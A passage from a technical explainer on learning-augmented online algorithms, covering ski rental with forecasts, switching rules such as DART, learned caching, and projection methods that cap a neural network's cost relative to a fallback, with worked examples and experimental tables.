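In ski rental, clipping applies to the purchase day. The break-even rule buys on day B, while a skier who always follows the forecast buys on day 1 or never. Suppose a skier wants to pay at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum, however bad the forecast. The worst case for a skier who plans to buy at the start of day k is that the season ends that evening. If k is at most B, the ratio of the skier's cost to the optimum is then 1 + (B − 1)/k, which stays below 1 + 1/λ as long as k is at least λB. If k is greater than B, the ratio is 1 + (k − 1)/B, which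 stays below 1 + 1/λ as long as k is at most B/λ, rounded up.

The skier can therefore choose any purchase day from λB to B/λ. Clipping the obedient skier's choice to this range turns "day 1" into day λB and "never" into day B/λ, which gives the rule of Kumar and colleagues:

- If y ≥ B, buy at the start of day λB, rounded up.
- If y < B, buy at the start of day B/λ, rounded up.

To check the robustness in every case, let k be the purchase day the rule selects. If the season ends before day k, the skier pays T in rent, which is optimal if T is at most B. If T is larger than B, k must be the late purchase day, so T is less than B/λ and the ratio is below 1/λ. If the season reaches day k, the skier pays k − 1 + B. After a long forecast, this is at most λB + B and the optimum is at least λB, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ. After a short forecast, it is at most B/λ + B and the optimum is B,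 so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

To bound the consistency, suppose the forecast is perfect. If it is shorter than B, the season ends before the purchase day, and the skier pays the optimum. If it is B or more, the skier pays at most λB + B, while the optimum is B. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + λ.

With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. This rule has a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3. The table compares its total cost with those of the two simpler rules.

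| Forecast | Season | Offline optimum | Obey the forecast | Rule with λ = 1/2 | Break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 300 days | 100 | 100 | 149 | 199 |
| 300 days | 50 days | 50 | 100 | 149 | 50 |
| 300 days | 1 day | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 days | 10,000 days | 100 | 10,000 | 299 | 199 |

If the forecast of 300 days is right, the skier pays 1.49 times the optimum, but if the season lasts only 50 days, the skier pays 2.98 times the optimum. In the shorter season, the skier pays 49 in rent and then buys skis for a single day, so the rule costs more than either of the rules it lies between. The cap limits only the ratio to the optimum, so the skier can still do worse than by obeying the forecast.

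A smaller λ improves the consistency guarantee but weakens the robustness guarantee. With λ = 0.1, the consistency is 1.1 but the robustness is 11. At λ = 1, the skier ignores the forecast and uses the break-even rule. When B is large, no deterministic rule can do better on both measures. Adjusting λ during use requires some evidence about the predictor's errors and a separate proof.

### When the forecast is slightly wrong

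For forecasts that are neither perfect nor useless, Kumar and colleagues prove that

ratio ≤ min{1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × optimum)}.

The first term is the cap proved above, and the second rises with the error. After a long forecast, the skier pays at most (1 + λ)B. The price B is at most the optimum plus η, because either the optimum is B or the forecast overshot by at least B − T days. The ratio is therefore at most (1 + λ)(1 + η/optimum), and 1 + λ is at most 1/(1 − λ).

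After a short forecast, the skier pays the optimum if the season lasts at most B days. If the season is longer but ends before day B/λ, the skier pays T, which is less than B + η. If the season reaches day B/λ, the forecast missed by more than B/λ − B days, so B/λ is less than η/(1 − λ). The skier pays at most B + B/λ, so the total is less than the optimum, B, plus η/(1 − λ).

Suppose λ is 1/2, the forecast is 120 days, and the season lasts 90. The bound is 1.5 + 30/(0.5 × 90), or about 2.17 times the optimal cost, while the skier pays 149 against an optimum of 90, or about 1.66 times. Once the error reaches three quarters of the optimum, this formula gives 3, and the cap keeps the bound from rising further.

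In a simulation with B = 100, Kumar and colleagues drew season lengths from 1 to 400 days, each equally likely, and added bell-shaped noise to them to get the forecasts. On average over 10,000 trials, the rule with λ = 1/2 beat the best random rule that uses no forecasts until the noise's standard deviation reached about 200 days. But the noise was equally likely to lengthen or shorten a forecast, while a predictor may miss in the same direction every time after a distribution shift. Three quarters of the simulated seasons were also long enough to make buying worthwhile, which favours a rule that buys early after a long forecast.

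Kumar and colleagues improve the trade-off by choosing the purchase day at random. Unlike the coin toss between two complete rules, their rule always sets a last possible purchase day and makes very early days unlikely enough to limit the expected cost. When B = 100 and robustness is about 3.1, consistency falls from 1.5 to about 1.22.

Knowing how often the forecast is right can help further. Purohit considers a classifier that predicts whether the season will reach B days and is right with a known probability. If that probability is one half, the best ratio is 1.58, the same as without a forecast, and it falls to 1 as the classifier becomes perfect. Purohit suggests measuring the probability on validation data, but a distribution shift can make that measurement wrong. The cap of 1 + 1/λ doesn't depend on it.

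A forecast can also include its uncertainty. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) uses a predicted probability for each season length and keeps the robustness at a chosen level. With B = 50 and a robustness of 1.7, the method's largest improvement over two rules modelled on those of Kumar and colleagues came when the season had a 70% chance of lasting 30 days and a 30% chance of lasting 120, two very different possibilities that a single predicted number would hide.

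### Blending scores instead of actions

Pokou (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation Under Unreliable Advice*, applies a fixed trust setting to services that choose an item for each arriving user. Each available item i gets a score

s(i) = (1 − λ) × predictor's score + λ × fallback's score,

and the service picks the item with the highest s(i). The scores and the rewards all lie between 0 and 1. In this problem a blend has a finite worst case, because no choice can lose more than 1.

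Pokou proves that the average reward per decision falls short of the best possible by at most

2 × [(1 − λ) × ε₁ + λ × ε₂],

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the predictor's and the fallback's largest errors on the available items, averaged over the decisions. The factor of 2 comes from the selection. If no blended score is off by more than e, the chosen item is overrated by at most e and the best item underrated by at most e, so the service loses at most 2e. With λ = 1/2, ε₁ = 0.8 and ε₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.9, which is hardly a guarantee when the largest possible loss is 1. Unless λ is 1, the limit also keeps rising with the predictor's error.

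The blend does protect against a wrong prediction when the fallback scores one item well above another. The predictor can score a bad item at most 1 higher than a better one, which adds at most 1 − λ to the bad item's lead. If the fallback scores the better item higher by more than (1 − λ)/λ, the predictor cannot overturn that choice. This margin is 1/3 when λ = 0.75, but it rises to 1 when λ = 0.5, where the fallback's choice is never completely safe.

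Pokou tested the rule on film ratings. The predictor's scores came from a model trained on past ratings, and the fallback relied mainly on a film's popularity. In the shifted test, more of the users came from a group whose tastes differed from those in the training data. In another test, the predictor's scores were biased for or against whole groups of films. The table gives the reward as a share of the best possible.

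| | Ordinary users | Shifted users | Biased scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 0.743 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| Blend | 0.746 | 0.905 | 0.721 |
| Popularity alone | 0.674 | 0.808 | 0.677 |

The blend made almost no difference to the reward. When Pokou added strong noise to the scores of the shifted users, the blend did slightly worse than the predictor alone, at 0.855 compared with 0.860. It most clearly affected how evenly the service showed different groups of films. With biased scores, the blend reduced the largest gap between a group's actual and intended share from 0.594 to 0.494, and an added penalty for groups already shown too often reduced it to 0.339.

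These results provide little evidence about protection from a failing predictor, because the predictor never failed badly. It earned a larger share of the possible reward from the shifted users than from the ordinary ones, and it beat popularity in all three tests. A harder test would need a shift large enough to make the predictor worse than the fallback.

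## Switching between the predictor and the fallback

Unlike a fixed trust setting, a switching rule can react when a predictor that has worked for months begins to fail. It simulates both the predictor and the fallback, keeps a running total of the loss each would have incurred, and follows one of them at a time.

Switching between the predictor and the fallback can itself incur a high cost. Metrical task systems are a standard model of this problem. A system is always in one of several states, which are set distances apart. At each step, an operator sees each state's cost for that step, chooses whether to move, and incurs the chosen state's cost plus any distance moved. In *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*, Antoniadis and colleagues give the example of an ice cream machine. Switching between its vanilla and chocolate modes costs 1. A vanilla order costs 1 in vanilla mode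 and 2 in chocolate mode, while a chocolate order costs 2 in chocolate mode and 4 in vanilla mode.

In their setting, the predictor recommends a state p at each step. Moving exactly there can be a mistake even if p is close to the best state, because two neighbouring states may have very different costs. The operator therefore moves to the state x with the smallest value of

cost of x in this step + 2 × distance from x to p.

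This filtered version of the predictions costs at most the offline optimum plus 4η, where η is the sum of the distances between the predicted and the optimal states. Replacing the optimal state o with x in a single step adds a detour of at most twice the distance from o to x, which is no more than twice the distance from o to p plus twice the distance from p to x. Since x minimizes the expression above, the total increase in cost is at most four times the distance from o to p. Replacing the states one step at a time gives the bound.

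### Limits that double

The deterministic rule, which Antoniadis and colleagues adapted from earlier work on moving servers between locations, gives the two methods alternating turns and doubles the limit each turn. The predictor's first limit is 1, the fallback's is 2, the predictor's next is 4, and so on. The operator follows a method as long as that method's running total, including the current step, stays within its limit. Then the other method's turn begins. If that method's total is already above its new limit, its turn ends at once and the operator doesn't move.

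The proof depends on an upper bound on the cost of switching. Both methods started in the same state, so the operator can always switch by retracing the first method's path to the start and then repeating the second method's path. A switch therefore costs at most the sum of the two running totals. Suppose the operator leaves one method at its limit of 8 and the other method's total is c. The switch costs at most 8 + c, and following the second method up to its limit of 16 costs at most 16 − c. The whole turn therefore costs at most 24, whatever c is.

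Let M be the limit in force when the input ends, and let C be the final total of the method that the operator is then following. The operator's total over all turns is below 2M + C. The method being followed has already passed its previous limit, M/4, so 2M is less than 8C and the operator's total is less than 9C. C is at most M, so the operator's total is also less than 3M. The other method has passed M/2, so 3M is less than six times that method's total. The operator's total is therefore at most 9 times that of the better method, provided that costs are scaled so that neither method's total is less than 1.

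If the fallback has a competitive ratio of r, the combined rule has a consistency of 9 and a robustness of 9r. These guarantees are weak for an easy problem. In the ice cream example, the standard fallback has a proven ratio of 3, so the combined robustness is 27, even though a machine that never changed mode would cost at most twice the optimum. In Antoniadis and colleagues' tests on this problem, however, the rule's cost was close to that of the better method.

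If the limits grow by a factor of g, the constant is 2g²/(g − 1) + 1, which is smallest at g = 2. But a factor of 1.01 worked best in all the experiments, even though it raises the guaranteed constant to about 205. *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (2022) shows that, without further assumptions about the costs, no deterministic switching rule can have both a consistency below 3 and finite robustness.

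### Ten steps with a failing predictor

Suppose a machine starts in mode A and changing modes costs 5. The predictor recommends mode A throughout, which costs 1 a step for five steps and then 8 a step. The fallback moves at once to mode B, where every step costs 2. The table shows the rule with doubling limits applied to this example.

| Step | Predictor's total | Fallback's total | Method followed | Its limit | Operator pays |
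|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Predictor | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | Predictor | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | Predictor | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | Predictor | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Predictor | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 13 | 17 | Predictor | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 21 | 19 | Fallback | 32 | 5 + 2 |
| 8 | 29 | 21 | Fallback | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 37 | 23 | Fallback | 32 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | Fallback | 32 | 2 |

At steps 2 and 5, the predictor exceeds its limit, but the operator stays in mode A because the fallback's total is already above its next limit. At step 7, the fallback is within its limit, so the operator switches.

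The operator's total cost is 26, compared with 45 for the predictor alone and 25 for the fallback alone. The offline optimum is 20, reached by staying in mode A for five steps and then moving to mode B. The operator's delay adds 6, because step 6 costs 8 in mode A and would have cost 2 in mode B. The operator's total and the optimum both include the cost of 5 for the move.

Switching can also make a mild failure worse. If mode A had a loss of 3 per step from step 6 on, the operator would switch at step 9 and the total loss would be 23, compared with 20 for staying with the predictor.

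### Switching at random

The randomized version, based on a method by Blum and Burch, gives each method a probability that falls as its losses rise relative to the other's. If the predictor's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, an operator following the predictor switches to the fallback with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%. An operator following the fallback stays with it. This produces the new probabilities with as little switching as possible.

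The expected cost is at most

(1 + ε) × cost of the better method + a constant × D/ε,

where D is the largest distance between two states and ε is a small number that the operator chooses. The factor of 9 has gone, but there is now an additive term that doesn't depend on how well either method does. With D = 5 and ε = 0.1, it is a multiple of 50. That matters little in a run that costs 10,000, but it could exceed every cost in the ten-step example. If states can be arbitrarily far apart, the bound is useless.

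### Adaptive Online Switching

*Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) avoids both the factor of 9 and the additive term by also assuming that, in each step, the cost rises by at least α for every unit of distance from the lowest-cost point. Its rule, Adaptive Online Switching, takes the filtered predictions, a fallback that always moves to the current step's lowest-cost point, and two parameters, δ and γ. Smaller values of δ and γ mean more trust in the predictions.

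An operator who is following the predictions switches to the fallback when

predictions' cost before this step + fallback's cost in this step + distance there and back < (1 + δ) × predictions' cost including this step.

All these costs count from when the operator last began following the predictions. The left side is the operator's total cost if it switches to the fallback for one step and then returns. The operator therefore leaves the predictions only if returning after one step would keep its total cost within 1 + δ times the cost of following the predictions.

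After switching to the fallback, the operator adds the fallback's cost since the switch to any increase in the distance back to the prediction. The operator stays with the fallback as long as this sum is at most (1 + δ) times the predictions' cost since the switch, plus γ times their cost since the operator last began to follow them.

The same test applies to the ten-step example, although that example uses a different fallback from the one in the proof. At step 6 the left side is 5 + 2 + 10 = 17, and the right side is 13 × (1 + δ). With δ = 0.5 the right side is 19.5, so the operator moves at once and the total is 20, the same as the optimum. With δ = 0.1 the right side is 14.3, so the operator doesn't move until step 10 and the total is 44.

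Rutten and colleagues prove a consistency of 1 + δ + γ. The robustness bound is finite only if δ is large enough for the given α. For example, δ = 0.5 is enough when α is 0.5 but not when α is 0.2. Even when the bound is finite, it grows exponentially as α × δ shrinks.

The assumption about α matters because it guarantees that following bad predictions adds to the accumulated cost. Suppose the lowest-cost point stays fixed while the predictions move one unit further away at every step. The distance back grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the accumulated cost of following the predictions grows with the square of that number. Eventually, a fraction δ of the accumulated cost must exceed the cost of a round trip.

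The rule also needs its running totals. Rutten and colleagues prove, under mild symmetry conditions, that a rule that uses only its current position, the current prediction and the current costs can't combine finite robustness with consistency below roughly 1/√(8α). For α = 0.01, this bound is about 3.5.

In Rutten and colleagues' experiment, a neural network switched six generators on and off to supply a computer server that also had a wind turbine. The network had learned from perfect forecasts of demand minus wind power, so they added errors to the forecasts in the test. When the errors were random noise, the rule did well even with δ = 0.01, and at high noise levels it matched or beat the fallback. But when every forecast was too high or too low by about 1 megawatt, the rule with δ = 0.01 cost much more than the fallback, and a δ of 0.1 worked better.

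### DART

*Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) presents DART, which does not need the assumption about α. DART takes any predictor, any fallback and a parameter ε. At each step, the operator follows the predictor with probability w and the fallback otherwise.

The probability w is 1 as long as the predictor's running total is at most 4/ε times the fallback's. When the predictor's total is higher than that, w falls by

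[ε/2 × predictor's cost in this step + (1 − w) × this step's cost in the predictor's state] / (2 × distance between the two methods),

but never below 0. The distance is the one at the previous step, and the predictor's cost includes its movement. Dividing by the distance means that w falls more slowly when the methods are far apart, which keeps the expected cost of moving small compared with the predictor's own cost.

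With ε = 0.5, the operator fully trusts the predictor until its total exceeds 8 times the fallback's. That never happens in the ten-step example, so the operator would follow the predictor to the end and pay 45. If mode A cost 100 a step from step 6 on, the predictor's total would reach 205 at step 7, exceeding 8 × 19 = 152. The update would then subtract 0.25 × 100/(2 × 5) = 2.5 from the probability w, so w would drop to its minimum of 0. The operator would pay 118 in total, compared with 505 for following the predictor alone.

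Christianson and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most 1 + ε times the predictor's cost and at most 2^(O(1/ε)) times the fallback's, where O(x) means at most a constant times x. They also show that this exponential trade-off is unavoidable in general, but if the two methods are never more than D apart, the second bound improves to O(1/ε) times the fallback's cost plus O(D/ε). The operator doesn't need to know D in advance.

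Exponential bounds quickly become too large to be useful. In *The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions*, Ali (2026) proves a similar guarantee, also without an additive term, whose main factor is e^(2/ε). That factor is about 55 at ε = 0.5 and about 485 million at ε = 0.1.

### How switching can go wrong

A rule that always followed the method with the lower total could switch constantly when the totals were close. If the lead changed every second step in the example, the operator would spend an average of 2.5 a step on moving. Doubling the limit each time it is passed prevents this, because even a total of a million passes only about 20 limits.

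But with doubling limits, the operator can also return to a method that has already failed. Suppose the predictor in the example works for 1,000 steps and then costs 8 a step. The operator leaves it at step 1,004, when its total passes 1,024. At step 1,022, the fallback's total passes 2,048. The predictor's total is then 1,176, well below its new limit of 4,096, so the operator returns to it for another 366 steps. By the end of those steps, the operator has paid 3,998, compared with 2,779 for the fallback alone. The guarantee still holds, but the operator pays more for the predictor's failure because its long good record kept its total low.

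All these rules also require the operator to work out the loss from the method not followed. This is easy for an ice cream machine, but when a driverless car brakes, the operator doesn't learn what would have happened if it had kept going. Zhao and colleagues describe a harder version of the problem, in which the operator can consult only one predictor per step and doesn't observe the losses the others would have incurred.

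It matters even more when the operator learns the cost of a step. In a metrical task system, the operator sees the cost before choosing a state. If mode A cost 1,000 at step 6, the predictor's total would be far above its limit of 16, so the operator would leave mode A first and incur only 7 for that step. If the operator learned the cost only afterwards, it would incur the full 1,000 and could not recover it by switching later. Heat forecasts are like the second case, because a city learns how much harm a missed warning did only after the heatwave.

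### Caches

In caching, the state is the set of items in the fast memory. Rebuilding it takes time, because replacing everything in a 100-item cache means loading 100 items. Antoniadis and colleagues therefore keep the existing items when their rule switches methods, and simulate the newly chosen method in the background. Whenever the real cache has to make room, they remove an item that the simulated cache doesn't contain. The real cache's contents gradually become more like the simulated cache's, though the real cache may miss some requests in the meantime.

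Running totals can also reveal errors late. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* that a common fallback, which removes the least recently used item, can itself be far from the optimum. The predictor may therefore make many mistakes before it looks worse than this fallback. According to *Toward Robust and Efficient ML-Based GPU Caching for Modern Inference* (2025), a rule that switches between the two has a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 2k for a cache that holds k items.

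Chen and colleagues look for individual mistakes instead. Their method, GUARD, divides time into phases. A phase ends once every item that was in the cache at its start has been requested or removed. If a program requests an item that the cache removed earlier in the same phase, the prediction behind the removal was probably wrong. GUARD then protects the returning item until the next phase and makes room by removing a random item left over from the start of the phase. Perfect predictions never trigger this response, so the consistency is 1. The robustness is about 12 for a cache of 100 items.

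They tested the methods on memory requests from 13 standard programs, using two simple predictors. POPU uses how often programs have requested an item to estimate when they will request it again, and PLECO also uses how recent those requests were. The table gives the average number of misses relative to the optimum.

| | PLECO | POPU |
|---|---|---|
| Following the predictions | 1.404 | 1.261 |
| Deterministic switching | 1.294 | 1.233 |
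| GUARD | 1.226 | 1.203 |

The switching rule's fallback was Marker, the random marking algorithm described earlier, which averaged 1.394 on its own. Switching therefore did better on average than either method it combined, and GUARD did better still.

Those averages come from predictors that were about as good as the fallback or better. In 2020, Antoniadis and colleagues ran tests that included much worse predictions. They used the same two predictors on location check-ins from a former social network, with a cache of 10 items, and on the starting stations of shared-bike trips, with a cache of 100. They used the random version of the combined rule, again with Marker as the fallback.

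| | Check-ins, PLECO | Check-ins, POPU | Bikes, PLECO | Bikes, POPU | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the predictions | 2.081 | 1.707 | 2.277 | 1.739 | 1.951 | 2.277 |
| Marker alone | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.861 | 1.861 | 1.597 | 1.861 |
| Random switching | 1.351 | 1.316 | 1.885 | 1.831 | 1.596 | 1.885 |

On the check-in data, following PLECO's predictions caused 56% more misses than Marker, while the switching rule caused only about 1% more. The rule was less successful at exploiting good predictions. On the bike-trip data, where following POPU's predictions beat Marker, the rule achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

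## Projecting the prediction into a set of affordable actions

A switching rule follows either the predictor or the fallback at a time. When the action is a quantity, such as how fast to charge a battery, an operator can instead stay as close to the prediction as a spending limit permits. The operator fixes a cost allowance μ in advance, then simulates the fallback and keeps a running total of its cost. At each step, the operator uses a projection, which selects the action closest to the prediction among those that keep total cost within (1 + μ) times the fallback's.

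Clipping also keeps the action within a range around the fallback's action, but that range has a fixed width. With projection, the range widens when the operator has spent less than the limit and narrows when spending gets close to it. The limit covers the total cost, so small deviations can't add up unnoticed.

### Why a simple budget fails

In a standard version of the problem, each step has an operating cost, which depends on the action and the current conditions, and a switching cost equal to half the squared distance from the previous action. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay* that a budget on the running total of these costs can leave the operator with no permitted action.

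Suppose μ is 0.5 and the fallback has incurred a cost of 2, so the operator's limit is 3. The operator has already reached that limit and is 2 units away from the fallback's position. In the next step, the fallback stays where it is at no cost, so the limit remains 3. Returning to the fallback's position would cost the operator ½ × 2² = 2, for a total of 5. Staying put would avoid this switching cost but incur an operating cost. If the operating cost is the squared distance from the fallback's position, the operator minimizes its cost for the step by moving two thirds of the way back, but this still adds 1.33 and exceeds the limit.

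The operator had kept within the budget at every earlier step, but the running total left out the future cost of being in the wrong position.

### A reserve for the way back

The remedy is to reserve enough of the budget to return to the fallback at any time. This is easiest when the switching cost is the distance itself rather than its square, the case that Li, Yang and Ren (2023) studied first in *Robustified Learning for Online Optimization with Memory Costs*. If the operator is a distance D from the fallback, a reserve of D is enough, because the distance to the fallback's next position is at most D plus the length of the fallback's own move, and the limit rises by at least the cost of that move.

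Squared switching costs require a larger reserve, because the fallback may move further away before the operator returns. Suppose D is 1, μ is 0.5, and the fallback moves 2 units in the opposite direction. It pays ½ × 2² = 2, so the limit rises by 3. The operator has to cover 3 units, which costs ½ × 3² = 4.5. The shortfall is 1.5, and no other move by the fallback makes it larger. In general, the largest shortfall occurs when the fallback moves by D/μ, and it equals ½(1 + 1/μ)D². An action is therefore permitted if

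cost so far, including this step + ½(1 + 1/μ)D² ≤ (1 + μ) × fallback's cost so far,

where D is the distance between that action and the fallback's. In the failed example, standing 2 units away would have required a reserve of 6, twice the entire budget.

With this condition in place, each step of the procedure is simple:

1. The operator observes the current conditions.
2. The fallback produces an action from its own earlier actions, as if it were running alone.
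3. The neural network proposes an action.
4. The operator takes the permitted action closest to the proposal.

For example, suppose the operator and the fallback both start at 0, μ is 0.5, and the operating cost of action x is (x − 2)². The fallback moves to 1 and has a total cost of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the limit is 2.25. Every action from about 0.64 to 1.69 then satisfies the condition. If the network outputs 1.5, the operator takes 1.5. If it outputs 3 or even 3,000, the operator takes 1.69.

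The guarantee follows by induction. At the first step, copying the fallback is permitted because both start from the same position. If the condition held at the previous step, the operator can move to the fallback's new position. The operating cost then equals the fallback's, and the reserve and the rise in the limit together cover the switching cost. No new reserve is necessary because the distance D is zero. At least one action is therefore always permitted. Since the reserve is never negative, the total cost at the end is at most (1 + μ) times the fallback's. The proof makes no assumption about the network. If the fallback has a competitive ratio of r, the combined rule has a robustness of (1 + μ)r.

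Li and colleagues use a larger reserve than this argument requires. For the simple switching cost above, their reserve is (1 + 1/μ₀)D², where μ₀ = √(1 + μ) − 1. When μ is 0.5, this is about 5.4D² instead of 1.5D². The extra margin lets the operator move some way towards the prediction in every step where the fallback incurs a cost.

The method also allows for costs that become known late. For example, a drone landing on a moving target may receive the target's speed after a wireless delay. The operator then adds a second reserve for each step whose cost is still unknown. This reserve also grows with the squared distance from the fallback, multiplied by a constant β that describes how sharply the operating cost can curve. The switching cost may also depend on several earlier actions. The proof requires the operator to know these constants or upper limits for them. If the operator uses too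 small a value of β, the reserve might not cover the cost of returning to the fallback.

### What a good prediction is worth

A cap relative to the fallback would be of little use if the operator could never benefit from the network. Li and colleagues therefore prove two upper limits, and the combined rule's cost is never above the smaller one:

- (1 + μ) × the fallback's cost
- (√(the network's cost) + √(KΔ))²

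The network's cost is what the operator would have paid by always following it. K is a constant of the problem, equal to 3 for the costs in the example above. Δ measures how much the fallback holds the operator back. In each step, it adds the amount by which the squared distance between the network's and the fallback's actions exceeds

(√(1 + μ) − 1)² / K × the fallback's cost in that step,

and it adds nothing if the squared distance is smaller. If Δ is zero, the combined rule costs no more than following the network throughout.

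With μ = 1 and K = 3, the permitted squared distance is about 0.057 times the fallback's cost. If the fallback's cost in a step is 10, the network can differ from the fallback by about 0.76 without adding to Δ, but if that cost is zero, any difference adds to Δ. The operator therefore has the most freedom when the fallback is doing badly, which is also when a better action helps most.

If the fallback incurs no cost in the first few steps, the operator has to copy it exactly, even if the network's predictions are perfect, so the rule cannot in general have a consistency of 1. Li and colleagues found an exception when the fallback's switching cost is at least a fixed amount ε in every step, for example because it is tracking an object that never stops moving. A large enough μ then lets the operator follow the network completely. But if K is 3, actions can differ by at most 1 and ε is 0.1,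 μ has to be about 41, and the cap is 42 times the fallback's cost.

### Charging electric vehicles

Li and colleagues tested the method on the batteries that charging stations use to absorb sudden demand from electric vehicles. The aim is to keep the charge near a target level without too much charging and discharging. They used Dutch charging station records from the first half of 2019 and treated the batteries as one large battery. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from one hour to the next, on data from January and February, adjusted its settings on March and April, and tested it on 24-hour periods in May and June. The fallback was an algorithm with the best known competitive ratio for this type of problem.

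To create larger shifts, they added random noise to some of the test samples without retraining the network. The table gives costs relative to the offline optimum for μ = 1. Each cell lists the average ratio, then the highest ratio in the test. The noisy columns use the strongest noise they tried, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the input range.

| | Ordinary data | 5% of samples noisy | 20% of samples noisy |
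|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.07 / 3.26 | 1.09 / 11.66 | 1.13 / 9.39 |
| Fallback alone | 1.60 / 1.73 | 1.60 / 1.73 | 1.60 / 1.73 |
| Combined, network trained with the projection | 1.11 / 1.29 | 1.16 / 3.22 | 1.27 / 3.17 |
| Combined, network trained separately | 1.24 / 2.42 | 1.25 / 2.42 | 1.25 / 2.42 |

On ordinary data, the combined rule's average ratio was close to the network's, and its highest ratio was lower than that of either method alone. The fallback and the network evidently performed poorly on different days.

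Li and colleagues call the highest ratio in the test a competitive ratio, although it is only a measurement. For μ = 1, they proved that the combined rule's cost is never more than twice the fallback's. Since the fallback's highest ratio was 1.73, the combined rule's ratio could have reached 3.46 in this test. It was measured at 1.29, but with noise it rose as high as 3.27 in one setting. This was still within the proven limit, but an engineer who had treated 1.29 as the worst case would have been badly wrong.

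Under noise, the combined rule's highest ratios were better than those of the network alone but worse than the fallback's, which stayed at 1.73 throughout. Li and colleagues describe the combined rule as better than the other algorithms on this measure, but an operator who cared only about the worst case would have done better with the fallback. The network alone still had the lowest average ratio, even with 20% of the samples noisy. In that setting, the combined rule's advantage was avoiding both the network's extreme ratios and the fallback's high average.

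On ordinary data, μ had some unexpected effects. With μ = 0.6, the combined rule averaged 1.47, only a little better than the fallback, and its highest ratio, 1.77, was slightly worse than the fallback's. With μ = 5, it averaged 1.04, better than the network alone, and its highest ratio was 1.30. The looser limit let the operator follow the network on most days and still corrected it on the worst ones. But μ = 5 guarantees only that the cost stays within six times the fallback's, so choosing μ from these results would give up a lot of proven protection for a small gain in the average.

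When the operator learned each hour's demand an hour late, the highest ratio was 8.42 for the network, 4.76 for the fallback, and 2.48 for the combined rule with μ = 1. The combined rule's average ratio was 1.36, much closer to the network's 1.28 than to the fallback's 2.31.

The method also works with a fallback that has no proven competitive ratio. Li and colleagues tried a simple rule that minimises only the current operating cost. Alone, the rule had an average ratio of 1.20 and a highest ratio of 2.09, while the combination had an average of 1.05 and a highest of 1.60. The guarantee then holds only relative to the simple rule, which may do arbitrarily badly.

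### Training the network with the projection in place

Engineers usually train a network to do well by itself and add the safeguard afterwards. The safeguard then changes many actions that were already good, and the network has not been trained to account for these changes. Engineers can instead train the network on the loss from the actions the operator finally takes.

This idea goes back to EC-L2O, which Li and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper on expert-calibrated learning. The operator chooses the action that minimises a weighted sum of the operating cost, the switching cost, the distance from the point with the lowest operating cost, and the distance from the network's proposal. Because EC-L2O does not use a projection, a very bad proposal can still pull the action a long way, and the proven limit on the cost ratio rises with the prediction error. In the charging test, EC-L2O's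 highest cost ratio was 2.06 on ordinary data and 5.97 with noise.

The training objective for EC-L2O has two parts:

w × excess prediction error + (1 − w) × cost after correction.

The first part counts only errors above a chosen threshold. Without this part, the network could learn poor proposals that lead to good actions only after the correction. Since the limit on the cost ratio depends on the prediction error, such proposals would weaken the protection.

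Li and colleagues tested EC-L2O in a simulated data centre that reduced its power use when wind and solar power fell short. They trained the network on the first two months of 2015 and tested it on the last nine. In these changed conditions, EC-L2O had a lower average cost than a network alone, and its highest ratio was not much above the fallback's.

Training through a projection is harder because the training procedure must calculate how a small change in the network's proposal would change the final cost. In the earlier example, the permitted actions ran from 0.64 to 1.69. If the network proposes 1.5, a small change in the proposal changes the action by the same amount. If it proposes 3, a small change has no effect on that step, because the action stays at 1.69. Each action also affects how much of the allowance remains for later steps, so the procedure has to track these effects through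 the whole sequence. The extra computation made little practical difference for the small network in the charging test, where training took about two minutes on a laptop instead of one.

Li and colleagues measured the benefit on a problem with a natural distribution shift. An operator schedules electricity production to meet the demand not covered by wind and solar power, and pays for both mismatches and changes in production. They trained the network on data from January and February 2015. The table gives results for September to December, again relative to the optimum, with μ = 0.4.

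| | Average cost | Highest ratio in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.45 | over 50 |
| Fallback alone | 1.53 | 5.00 |
| Switching between the two | 1.75 | 6.41 |
| Combined, network trained separately | 1.70 | 6.09 |
| Combined, network trained with the projection | 1.39 | 6.09 |

With separate training, the combined rule had a higher average cost than either of the methods it combined. Training with the projection brought that average below the network's own. It did not change the highest ratio, which stayed below the proven limit of 1.4 × 5.00 = 7.

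In the charging test, training with the projection gave a similar gain on ordinary data, lowering the average ratio from 1.24 to 1.11. But when 20% of the samples had the strongest noise, the separately trained network had a slightly better average and a much lower highest ratio. Training with the projection still fits the network to past conditions, so its benefit can disappear after a shift. The cap of 1 + μ times the fallback's cost doesn't depend on the network's training.

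### Water tanks and lasting deviations

In the charging problem, an operator who copies the fallback's latest action immediately returns to the fallback's position. But if one of the water tanks that Yang and colleagues studied holds 5 cubic metres less than it would have under the fallback, copying the fallback's pumping keeps it 5 cubic metres lower for the rest of the day.

Their controller limits risk rather than cost. The risk adds up the squared distance of the water level from half full and the squared energy use, and it must stay within 1 + μ times the fallback's at every hour. The set of safe actions contains those that satisfy

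risk so far + q × (difference in water level)² ≤ (1 + μ) × fallback's risk so far,

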